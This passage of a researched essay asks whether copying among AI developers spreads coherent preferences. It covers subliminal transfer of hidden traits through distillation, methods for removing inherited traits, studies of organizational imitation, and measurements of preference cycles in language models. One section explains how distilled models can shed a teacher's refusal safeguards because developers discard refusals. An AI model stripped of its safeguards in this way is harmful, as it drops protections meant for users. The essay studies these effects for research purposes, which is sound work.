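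| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer does not require a shared starting point. With different initial weights and data order, 19% of runs beat every control, and chance alone would seldom have produced more than about 2%. But transfer is much weaker without one. The medians also overstate what a typical student gained, because they leave out every run that failed to beat the controls.

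These models are small, most with 160 million parameters, and the traits are mostly preferences for animals. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language. The results may not hold for larger commercial models or more complicated traits.

Blank and colleagues found that subliminal learning required an adaptive optimizer, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, but Tang and colleagues obtained it with plain gradient descent by using a much higher learning rate. They also showed that even a crude signal can transmit part of a preference. When they replaced a Pythia teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random in the same proportions, students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo.

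The advantage of a shared base largely disappeared in on-policy distillation. Students acquired the preference in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and in 13 of the 30, a teacher built on another model transmitted it more strongly than a teacher built on the student's own model. One reason is that the teacher's probabilities can reveal the preference directly. A teacher with a preference for bears gives "bear" a slightly higher probability in many places where the word never appears. When the researchers excluded animal names from the loss in a variant of the method, almost nothing passed from Pythia's 160-million-parameter model to its 410-million-parameter one, though some transfer remained when the teacher and student were built on the same model.

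Hidden traits therefore pass strongly between models that share a base, but weakly between lineages when the student sees only text. Visible behaviour, such as a way of solving equations, can pass in both cases because the student only has to imitate the text it sees. Most copying between competitors uses text, so hidden hitchhiking traits should stay mostly inside lineages, where fine-tuning also preserves them in the weights. Tang and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 as exceptions, in which preferences crossed between model families through filtered prose, which can carry more meaning than numbers.

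Hidden traits may also transfer with little data. In on-policy distillation, a few hundred different texts, each reused several times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. If training on text alone worked the same way, much of a trait could still transfer even if a barrier cut harvested data by 99%, though nobody has tested this between commercial models.

### Removing what the student picked up

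Developers can reduce the transfer of some hidden traits. Early in training, Yanagisawa and colleagues penalized the student for drifting from its original behaviour, then gradually lifted the penalty. In the mathematics experiments, this reduced the average rise in the animal preference from 3.3 points to 0.85, while the average gain in accuracy fell only from 23.0 points to 22.2. Kitkana and Arora tried the same method on their digit reader and found that it mostly delayed the transfer, lowering accuracy on digits only from 55% to 49%.

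Egan and colleagues look for a trait without knowing what it is. They fine-tune copies of one base model on several sets of data from the same teacher, including numbers and data from other unrelated tasks. Each task changes the weights differently, but the teacher's preference should push them in nearly the same direction every time. By isolating the most consistent direction, the researchers recovered the animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no effect on the tasks. The method can't separate a harmful trait from a useful one that is equally consistent, so a person still has to examine the result.

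### Why safeguards can disappear

Anthropic claims that models made by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep their teacher's safeguards, but if visible behaviour passes so easily, a student should also learn when its teacher refuses to help. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic repeated the concern in its October statement and named Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which an American centre had assessed as the open model most capable of cyberattacks. That assessment concerns GLM-5.3's capabilities and doesn't show that copying removed Claude's safeguards. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its claim.

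The claim is still plausible, because a student model learns mainly the behavior that the developer's questions elicit from the teacher. A developer that wants better code asks about code, and those questions seldom call for a refusal. The developer will probably discard any refusals as useless, so the student can acquire the teacher's programming skill without its caution. The student may also lose safeguards of its own, since earlier research cited by Yanagisawa and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken them.

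The same unevenness could make a student incoherent even when both models start out coherent. Suppose the teacher ranks the professor's three job contracts A, B, C from best to worst, while the student's base model ranks them C, A, B. The distillation data include choices between A and B and between B and C, but not between A and C. A student that copies the teacher's answers and keeps its old preference between A and C will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A dean could then charge it for a series of trades that leaves it with the contract it started with, even though it learned every answer correctly.

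## What happened when firms and states copied the successful

Companies and governments copied one another long before AI developers did, and researchers have studied what happened to some of the copiers. They found, often in the same study, that organizations copied both practices that worked and practices that only made them look good. The first finding supports the view that copying spreads better designs, and the second supports the view that developers copy apparent success.

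### Early and late adopters

The classic case is civil service reform in American cities, which began hiring officials by examination instead of rewarding political supporters with jobs. The sociologists Tolbert and Zucker followed the reform from 1880 to 1935. Before about 1915, cities seemed to adopt it to solve specific problems. After that, a city's circumstances predicted adoption less well, and Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the reform was spreading because people had come to expect it of a city.

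This evidence is indirect. In *What Bandwagons Bring*, Staw and Epstein (2000) cite an objection by the sociologist Scott that most such studies show only that practical need stopped predicting adoption. Something other than legitimacy could have driven the later adoptions. A late city might have copied the reform because the early cities' experience had convinced its officials that it worked, or because copying is an easy way to find a solution when nobody understands the problem well.

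Research on hospitals also looked at the consequences of copying. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity?*, studied the use of total quality management (TQM), a set of methods for measuring and improving how staff do their work, in more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters tailored TQM to their own hospitals to gain efficiency. Later adopters took the standard version and gained legitimacy, which the researchers measured by a national accreditation body's ratings. Barreto (2000), who reviews this work in a doctoral thesis, reports that conforming to the standard version also lowered measures of efficiency.

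The late-adopting hospitals may still have made a sensible choice. Staw and Epstein point out that a hospital that ignores accreditation standards risks severe sanctions, so a good rating can be worth some lost efficiency.

Late adopters can also do worse even if they don't care about legitimacy. Suppose a programme would benefit three hospitals by 8, 5 and 2 units and harm a fourth by 1. The hospitals with the most to gain adopt it first. The fourth sees that the other three gained 5 on average, adopts the programme and loses 1. The programme did succeed at the other three, but its success depended on needs the fourth didn't share.

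### Fashionable techniques in large companies

Staw and Epstein asked whether popular practices pay in industries where no regulator demands them. They studied 100 of the largest American industrial companies and three techniques popular in the early 1990s: quality programmes, work teams and employee empowerment. They counted the press articles linking each company with these techniques. They also used data from Easton and Jarrell, who had interviewed managers to separate serious total quality management programmes from nominal ones. By that test, 36 of the 100 companies had a programme.

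The companies that followed the fashion did not become more profitable. Those with a larger share of their press coverage on the three techniques earned slightly less the next year, but Staw and Epstein found no such difference in how profitability changed over three to five years.

The reputations of companies that adopted total quality management (TQM) did improve. *Fortune* magazine asks executives and financial analysts to rate companies in their industry. Staw and Epstein estimated that between 1991 and 1995, companies with a TQM programme gained 0.35 points (0.4 standard deviations) on this survey relative to companies without one, after controlling for size and profitability. By the same estimate, a company without a programme would have needed profits about 1.5 standard deviations higher to gain as much.

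Staw and Epstein found that press coverage improved a company's reputation even after controlling for whether it had a TQM programme. Chief executives' salaries and bonuses also rose if the press linked their company with the techniques, but their long-term pay, which usually depends on meeting performance goals, did not.

Raters gave companies that used the techniques higher marks for innovation and quality of management, but not for financial soundness, use of assets or value as a long-term investment. Financial analysts and rival executives reacted in much the same way. Their expertise therefore seems to have kept them from being swayed by the techniques only where they had figures to check.

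The finding on profits is less certain than the one on reputation. Staw and Epstein estimated that TQM raised profitability by 0.16, with a standard error of 0.18, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.94. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about a fifth of a standard deviation to a gain of just over half. That range includes a gain as large as the one in reputation, so a sample of a hundred companies was too small to rule it out.

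A comparison between companies can also fail to show a benefit that they all share. Staw and Epstein mention evidence that the quality movement narrowed the gap between American and Japanese products, and they acknowledge that once a practice is widespread, it explains less of the difference between companies. Similarly, if all AI developers had copied a useful technique, comparing their results would not reveal its benefit.

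*The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a later study that found the effect on reputation for technology too. The study covered 109 companies and eight innovations, including data warehouses and groupware. The more often articles mentioned a company together with an innovation that was gaining popularity, the better the company scored in the following *Fortune* ranking.

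### Portuguese banks and their branches

Barreto's thesis tests whether Portuguese bank managers copied one another in opening branches, a decision that cost more than a management programme and was easier to observe. Deregulation had left managers unsure what to do. Between 1988 and 1996, their banks opened branches at a rate not seen elsewhere in Europe, although any bank's customers could use a shared network of cash machines.

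He sorted 26 banks into five categories that the press, regulators and analysts already used, such as state-owned retail banks and foreign wholesale banks. He then checked whether each bank did what its category had done the year before, and whether it did what the most profitable fifth of banks had done. The last column of the table gives the number of matches expected if the banks had ignored each other.

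| What the bank did | Matches | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Opened branches, or didn't, like most of its category the year before (182 decisions) | 150 | 109.4 |
| Opened branches, or didn't, like most top performers the year before (182 decisions) | 79 | 85.2 |
| Opened a branch in an area where one of its category had just done so | 163 | 41.1 |
| Opened a branch in an area where a top performer had just done so | 24 | 8.0 |

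When deciding whether to expand, banks followed others of their own kind and showed no visible sign of following the most successful ones. When choosing where to expand, they matched top performers three times as often as chance would predict, and banks of their own kind four times as often as chance. Barreto calculated that the association with their own kind was more than ten times as strong as the one with top performers, but part of that difference arises because top performers had opened branches in far fewer places.

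The first row of the table is weaker evidence of copying than it appears. Barreto's figures imply that banks expanded 87% of the time when most banks in their category had expanded the year before, and 31% of the time otherwise. Suppose retail banks open branches in 87% of years and wholesale banks in 31%, because only retail banks need branches. The table would then look much the same even if no bank copied another.

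The published version of the research, *To conform or to perform?* (Barreto and Baden-Fuller, 2006), partly answers this objection. It distinguished locations that looked attractive for a particular bank from those that didn't, and found that banks followed their group into both. A shared business model can explain why two retail banks choose the same growing suburb, but it less easily explains why one would follow the other to a place that didn't suit it.

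Copying also seems to have reduced profits. In the thesis, each additional branch lowered a bank's return on assets (its profit as a share of everything it owns) by 0.0013 percentage points. The average bank added 85 branches, for a total drop of 0.11 points, or almost a tenth of the 1.15% that banks earned at the start. This estimate counts all new branches, including those a bank would have opened without copying others. The 2006 article reports a negative effect specifically from imitative branching.

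Barreto argues that opening branches may have been profitable while few banks did it and become unprofitable as others joined in, because they were all competing for the same deposits. The banks' losses therefore don't necessarily mean that the first to expand made a mistake. Imitators can ruin a successful strategy by copying it. The replicator equation allows for this if a design's payoff depends on how many others use it, but selection then no longer reliably raises the average payoff.

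### Evidence that conforming helps

Heugens and Lander (2009) provide the main evidence against reading these studies as showing that imitation is mostly vanity. Their meta-analysis, *Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)*, pooled the results of many earlier studies and found that organizations that adopted the standard template of their field improved both their substantive performance and their symbolic performance, meaning how others regarded them. It also found that social pressure had only a weak influence on what organizations did, and that the strength of these processes varied from one field to another.

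Their result should count for more than any single study of 26 banks or 100 companies. It suggests that organizations that conform do a little better on average, in performance as well as reputation. But the average can't explain why. Successful organizations may have more money to spend on what everyone recommends, in which case success causes conformity. Conforming may also bring in customers and funding because others approve of it, which would improve results even if the practice itself did nothing. In either case, anyone who judged the practice by its users' results would overrate it.

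Studies of banks elsewhere also found some benefit in conformity. *Transformation of corporate scope in US banks* (Cetorelli, Jacobides and Stern, 2017) found that American banks that expanded into new kinds of business did worse on average, but those that stayed close to the typical combination of businesses did better than those that diversified in other ways. That combination may be typical because banks had learned that its parts work well together. Miller and Eden (2006) cite research by Deephouse in which firms performed best when they balanced similarity to their rivals with difference from them. An organization might therefore benefit from copying the basics of its industry but do worse if it copied everything.

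### Armies and ministries

Governments have fewer chances than companies to find out whether a practice they have copied works. In *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), the political scientist João Resende-Santos examined how Argentina, Brazil and Chile rebuilt their armies on European models. He built on Waltz's argument that competition makes states imitate successful ones, and expected the countries that felt most threatened to copy fastest and most thoroughly.

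Chile hired a German officer, Emil Körner, to train its army in 1885, when Prussia's victory over France was still recent. Chile's rival Argentina later brought in German instructors too. Brazil sent officers to train in Germany, but in 1919, after Germany had lost the First World War, it invited a French military mission instead.

These governments based their copying on outcomes, which is the kind of imitation most likely to spread better designs. But major wars are rare, and their results depend on population, industry and allies as well as how an army trains its officers. Germany's defeat by a larger coalition was poor evidence against its staff system. Chile also adopted Germany's uniforms and parade step, which had little to do with winning battles.

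Argentina, Brazil and Chile never fought one another after these reforms, so nobody can say which had copied best. Körner joined the winning side in Chile's civil war of 1891, but a single victory with many other causes can't show how well the copying worked. Peace might mean the reforms succeeded because the new armies deterred attack, but it would also have lasted if no neighbour had planned to attack.

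Copying can fail more completely in civilian government. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock argue in *Building State Capability* (2017) that many governments adopt the form of a working institution without its function. They call this isomorphic mimicry and compare it to harmless snakes that have the colouring of venomous ones. For example, a government might pass a modern procurement law and set up the agency it requires, while officials keep giving contracts to their friends.

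Foreign donors can make this worse. They can check within months that a law exists, but finding out whether officials obey it takes years, so a government can keep its funding by passing laws. Andrews had earlier found that African governments were better at drawing up budgets than at carrying them out. Much of this evidence consists of case studies, and a poor government may fail to enforce a good law simply because it lacks money or trained staff. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock recommend starting from a local problem, trying small changes and keeping those that work, which resembles what the early hospitals did with TQM.

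### When copying tracked merit

No study here compares the conditions for successful copying, so any conclusion about them is an inference from a few dissimilar cases. The clearest pattern is that fashion seems to matter more where results are hard to check. The raters in the *Fortune* survey gave firms extra credit for fashionable techniques when judging management quality, which they couldn't check, but not on financial questions, which they could. *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* argues that practices such as quality circles and downsizing tend to spread by bandwagon because their gains are hard to quantify.

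A firm's reputation can come to match its results once those results are clear. IBM topped the *Fortune* survey from 1983 to 1986, when its profits were strong, fell to 354th in 1994 after two years of losses, and recovered to 37th by 1999. Where results are unclear, a practice can remain popular for much longer. Nine years after Westphal and his colleagues published their study of how quality programmes spread among hospitals, Alexander (2006) wrote that the programmes' effectiveness had yet to be documented, especially for the performance of the hospital as a whole.

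Copying also worked better when organizations could separate the useful part of a practice from the rest. Hospitals that adopted total quality management (TQM) early chose the parts that suited them, while later adopters took the standard package. An army can't easily tell which part of a foreign military system led to victory, so it has reason to copy all of it.

Imitators also need to see failures. Donors who see a new law but not that behaviour stayed the same will recommend that law to the next country. But visible failure may not be enough to stop imitation, as the Portuguese banks show. Deposits per branch fell throughout the expansion, which Barreto could calculate from the banking association's figures, yet the banks kept opening branches.

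One explanation is that decision makers may gain from conforming even when the organization loses, so good information helps only if they also have a reason to act on it. Barreto suggests that a bank that departs from its group may find less support if it later gets into trouble. The chief executives in Staw and Epstein's sample were paid more for following fashions that brought no measurable profit.

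### What carries over to AI developers

These findings apply to AI only by analogy, because none of the studies includes an AI developer. The analogy seems strongest for the findings about feedback. A developer that borrows a technique for writing code can run the resulting programs and count how many work, often on the same day. For this kind of skill, developers should be fairly good at copying the techniques that work.

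Consistency across tasks is more like management quality in the *Fortune* survey. Customers form an impression of it but seldom measure it, and an agent may make contradictory decisions months apart. A developer with an excellent coding model could then gain a reputation for reliable agents as well, and others might copy its whole approach to building agents because of its coding results.

Developers can test a borrowed training technique on its own to see whether it is useful, which gives them an advantage over the hospitals that adopted late. But if they adopt a base model, they have to import a whole system, as the South American armies did.

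Anyone can test a released AI model and publish its mistakes, but a company that uses AI agents internally has little reason to announce that they wasted its money.

The analogy fails in one respect, because AI developers can copy more exactly than firms or states can. A bank can open a branch across the street from a rival's, but it can't reproduce the rival's staff, training and habits. A developer that downloads a model's weights gets a system that behaves just like the original under the same conditions. Copying the weights therefore can't create the gap between form and function that Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock describe, though the gap can appear later if the developer uses the model for work it wasn't built for.

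Distillation copies a model inexactly, and it can reproduce the model's style without its accuracy, as happened with early student models trained on ChatGPT's outputs. States had a similar problem when they copied the form of successful ministries but not how well they worked. Later student models did better at mathematics, where developers could check the answers, so the same method gave better results when feedback was clear.

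Exact copying limits selection because it rules out the lucky mistakes that Alchian saw when firms imitated one another. A thousand companies running the same weights make no such mistakes until they start to modify the weights.

Exact copying also allows tests that no army or ministry could run. A developer can give identical copies of a model the same year of simulated purchases a thousand times, then change one instruction and run the year again. A fault found in one copy exists in all the others. If someone pays for the tests, AI developers could therefore learn much faster whether a borrowed design makes consistent decisions than Chile could learn whether it had hired the right officers.

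The Portuguese branch example applies only partly to AI models. Each new branch took deposits from the others, so the strategy worked less well as more banks adopted it. A model doesn't become worse at arithmetic or at keeping to a budget because a competitor uses the same one. But its developer may earn less as copies appear, and could abandon a coherent design because it no longer brings in enough money.

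## Whether AI systems have become more coherent

If competition and copying spread coherence, newer and more capable AI systems should choose more consistently than earlier ones. Researchers have started to test this, but they use "coherence" for two different properties, and a system can have one without the other.

### Two measures

One way to test coherence is to have a model choose between pairs of outcomes and check whether its choices fit a single ranking. The clearest failure is a cycle, like the professor's preferences among the three job contracts. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular.

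Models often answer the same question differently when asked again, so researchers usually fit a utility function that allows for noise. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The chance that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns the result into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks the better outcome 84% of the time. The researchers fit the utilities to some of a model's choices and then check how many of the remaining choices they predict.

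The other method splits a model's errors into a consistent part (bias) and an inconsistent part (variance). Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call the inconsistent share error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one that errs differently each time scores close to 1.

On a pass-or-fail test, this formula oddly counts a model that passes 90% of the time as more incoherent than one that passes half the time. A model that passes with probability p has an error of 1 − p and a variance of p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. Hägele and colleagues scored programming tasks this way. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version based on the KL divergence, and they found similar patterns with other versions.

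The two measures can also conflict. An agent that always gives the professor's circular answers has no variance, yet it will pay to trade in a circle. The competition argument is mostly about that kind of waste, so cycles are more relevant evidence than variance.

### Choices among 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, showing each pair in both orders. More capable models, as measured by MMLU, a general-knowledge test, had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled groups of three events formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A utility function also predicted more capable models' choices better, and the value these models put on a gamble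 came closer to its expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

Newer models also do well on this kind of test. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus, on four subjects. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Averages for individual models ranged only from 93.4% to 95.6%, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well as the rest. If this test captured everything that matters about coherence, selection would have very little variation to act on.

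### Changes in wording and order

Averaging a model's choices over different orderings of the options can hide inconsistency. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, it picks each option 50% of the time on average, and the analysis treats it as indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues defend this by arguing that a model forced to choose has no other way to express indifference. That is plausible when two options are nearly equal, but a customer's agent usually sees the options in only one order and will act on the answer that order produces.

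The order in which options are presented can also affect whether a model's choices fit a consistent ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested models on pairs of moral violations at six levels of severity, with each pair in both orders. At the four most severe levels, only one of Llama 4's eight sets of choices fitted a consistent ranking, and the choices no longer did so when the researchers reversed the order. In three of the eight sets, the model's choices among the same three moral principles were intransitive, which suggests a recurring fault rather than random noise.

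A model's preferences may also depend on whether it reasons before answering. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A discussion of *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, a later rerun of this test, quotes Mazeika as saying that such rates move much closer to one for one when models reason first. The original utilities may therefore describe a model's quick answers better than those it gives after reasoning.

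Other studies found similar instability. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) concluded that surveys of models' cultural values are unreliable, in part because the results can reflect the survey's design. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that the numbers models assign to a person's preferences don't fit one stable set of dollar values. In *FramingQA* (2026), nine models answered questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics with different assumptions built in. High average accuracy coexisted with almost no robustness to changes in those assumptions.

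Newer models aren't always more consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested models as judges of long answers to questions and found cyclic preferences in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, but in 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5, which are both more recent.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that noise around a single ranking doesn't explain these failures. They gave seven open models four tasks with 50 items each, such as choosing which of two people a runaway car should hit or which of two cities is larger. Suppose a model has one ranking and the same amount of noise for every item. If it picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more than noise could explain, even with wording and order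 held fixed.

The rule is stricter than a ban on cycles, because a model that picked A over C only 60% of the time would break it while still preferring A to C. This helps explain how Mazeika and colleagues could find so few cycles. But Chawla and colleagues also found cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it chose to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

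They suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each internally consistent. If it follows the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B each a third of the time, it will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Voters split evenly among these rankings would produce the same cycle by majority vote. In most cases, a mixture of rankings predicted the models' other choices at least as well as a single ranking.

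The estimated number of rankings allows a rough comparison between generations of the same family:

| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives of isotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

Google's Gemma became more consistent about car-accident dilemmas but less consistent about jokes. Alibaba's Qwen became more consistent about jokes and cities but not about the dilemmas. The newer models are also larger. The estimates for Qwen 2.5 on the dilemmas and Qwen 3.6 on half-lives are unreliable because the fitting procedure didn't converge properly. Chawla and colleagues add that nobody has independently confirmed that the inferred rankings exist inside the models, and that correlated noise could look much like them.

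### Preferences that don't affect the work

A model can rank outcomes consistently without acting on the ranking. Zhou and Ackerman asked seven models for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. They told each model that if its entry won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had earlier ranked high or low. Judges who didn't know which entry was which preferred the one written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%).

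When the researchers added an appeal to try hard, the judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work and the judges could have noticed. The rankings therefore seem to have made no difference to what a customer would receive, and competition can't reward a trait that has no effect on results. The rankings might still matter when an agent makes the choices itself, as a purchasing agent does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues come closer to this situation in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They ask a model for its probabilities and its decision, then work out which costs would best justify the decision.

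### Errors that vary from run to run

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. When models reasoned longer or took more actions, inconsistency made up a larger share of their errors.

Harder questions take longer to answer, so difficulty could explain the link between length and incoherence. The researchers therefore also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments still leave the conclusion open. For example, a model may reason longer because an attempt has already gone wrong, in which case the inconsistency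 would cause the extra length rather than result from it.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, on easy questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Their total error fell throughout. If a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.30, and a larger one has 0.05 and 0.15, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75% even though the variance halves. The online post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the paper and its publicity blur this technical measure with the ordinary meaning of incoherence. The objection is fair, because a system can become more consistent overall while variance makes up a larger share of its error.

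Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias. With five answers from the larger model in the example, variance falls from 0.15 to 0.03 and error-incoherence from 75% to 37.5%. Customers can therefore get somewhat more consistent answers by paying to run a model several times, but averaging doesn't help once an agent has taken an action it can't undo, such as spending money. Hägele and colleagues did their research in summer 2025, so it doesn't cover models released in 2026.

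### Selection, training or inheritance

Greater consistency in more capable models is weak evidence of selection between developers. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, all made by Alibaba, so competition between developers can't explain the differences among them. Training and size probably explain those differences, although competition may still influence which training methods remain in use.

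Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and they suspect overlapping training data is the cause. Shared teachers could have the same effect. Part of the trend may also come from models' answers becoming less noisy, because noise lowers the correlation between their measured utilities. If two models' true utilities have a correlation of 0.9 but half the variance in each model's measurements is noise, the observed correlation will be 0.45. If noise falls to 5% of the variance, the observed correlation will rise to about 0.86, even though the true utilities are no more alike.

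Models still differ in some ways, including how often they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. The models performed similarly in coordination and competition. But in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does than if both do, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size or generation did.

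Each developer's own training therefore seems to matter more than what the developer copies from rivals, at least for this trait. However, this variation is in what a model pursues, not how coherent it is.

### Biases that follow the base model

Shared inconsistencies among related models would be better evidence of inheritance than a general rise in coherence would be. Studies of framing give mixed results. *DeFrame* (2026) found that framing tended to shift several models in the same direction on each task, and generally had a smaller effect on larger models. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) found differences between model families but couldn't determine their cause. Some inconsistencies may therefore come from human writing that all models learn from, and others from a particular lineage.

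Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) report the closest thing to a direct test in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, repeating each pairing three times. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, in which a number mentioned in a question influences the answer.

Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On average, two models with different bases were 12% further apart than two with the same base, while two models with different instruction data were 4% further apart than two with the same data. For a few biases, the two original fine-tuned models leaned in opposite directions, and most of the retrained models kept the direction of their base.

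Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. One of the datasets, ShareGPT, consists of conversations people had with ChatGPT, so training on it is a form of distillation. The biases of the models trained on it still resembled those of their own base model more than those of other models distilled from ChatGPT. Training on many more of a teacher model's answers might overwrite more of the base model's tendencies.

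This supports inheritance through shared weights. But each comparison involved only two bases, the models are small and old by current standards, and the researchers didn't control for differences in capability. T5 and OLMo also have different architectures. Many of the 32 biases are errors of judgment that wouldn't make an agent trade in a circle.

### A test by ancestry

No published study appears to have compared preference cycles within and across lineages while controlling for capability. Researchers could do so by giving many models from several lineages the same groups of three options, in several wordings and in both orders, and recording which groups produced cycles. They could then estimate how far shared ancestry predicts shared cycles:

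S_ij = a + b × B_ij + c × T_ij + d × K_ij.

Here S_ij is the number of cycles that models i and j share beyond what unrelated models would share. B_ij is 1 if they have the same base model and 0 otherwise, T_ij is defined the same way for a shared teacher, and K_ij is their average capability. A clearly positive b would point to inheritance through weights, and a clearly positive c to inheritance through distillation. If both were close to zero, the shared cycles would more likely come from similar training or from the questions themselves.

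The baseline for shared cycles, like the one for shared mistakes on multiple-choice tests, has to allow for groups of options that confuse every model. If two unrelated models each produce cycles in 50 of 1,000 groups, they will share 2.5 on average when every group is equally confusing, but 25 when all the cycles fall among the same 100 groups.

Shared teachers are hard to identify because developers rarely disclose them. *LLM DNA* (2025) proposes tracing a model's descent by summarizing its behaviour in a short list of numbers. Researchers would need to use one set of questions to infer descent and another to measure cycles, or they would count the same similarity twice. Distant ancestors might matter too, since all three lineages in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) still expressed a teacher's trait after ten generations.

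### Whether inconsistency costs a developer anything

The competition argument depends on customers or rivals penalizing incoherence, and there is little direct evidence that they do. In Affonso's results, a company that switched from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would have replaced a model that cooperated 50.3% of the time with one that cooperated 6.3% of the time. According to Affonso, no current framework for deploying models tracks or guarantees the stability of such behaviour. He did not examine whether customers noticed the change or left because of it.

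Developers do compete on long tasks, where occasional mistakes add up, as with the faster but less coherent agent described earlier. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* cites the industry's eagerness to improve on a benchmark from METR, a research organization, that measures the length of tasks a model can complete. A developer whose models lose track of what they are doing will fall behind on such tests.

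A long programming task has a fixed goal, and a model can complete it without ever facing a choice that exposes circular preferences. A market test would need to compare models that have similar accuracy and prices but differ in how often they show circular preferences, then check whether the more consistent ones gained users. Services such as OpenRouter already record which models customers use, but the test also needs a measurement of how often circular preferences appear in the purchases and plans that those customers delegate to AI.
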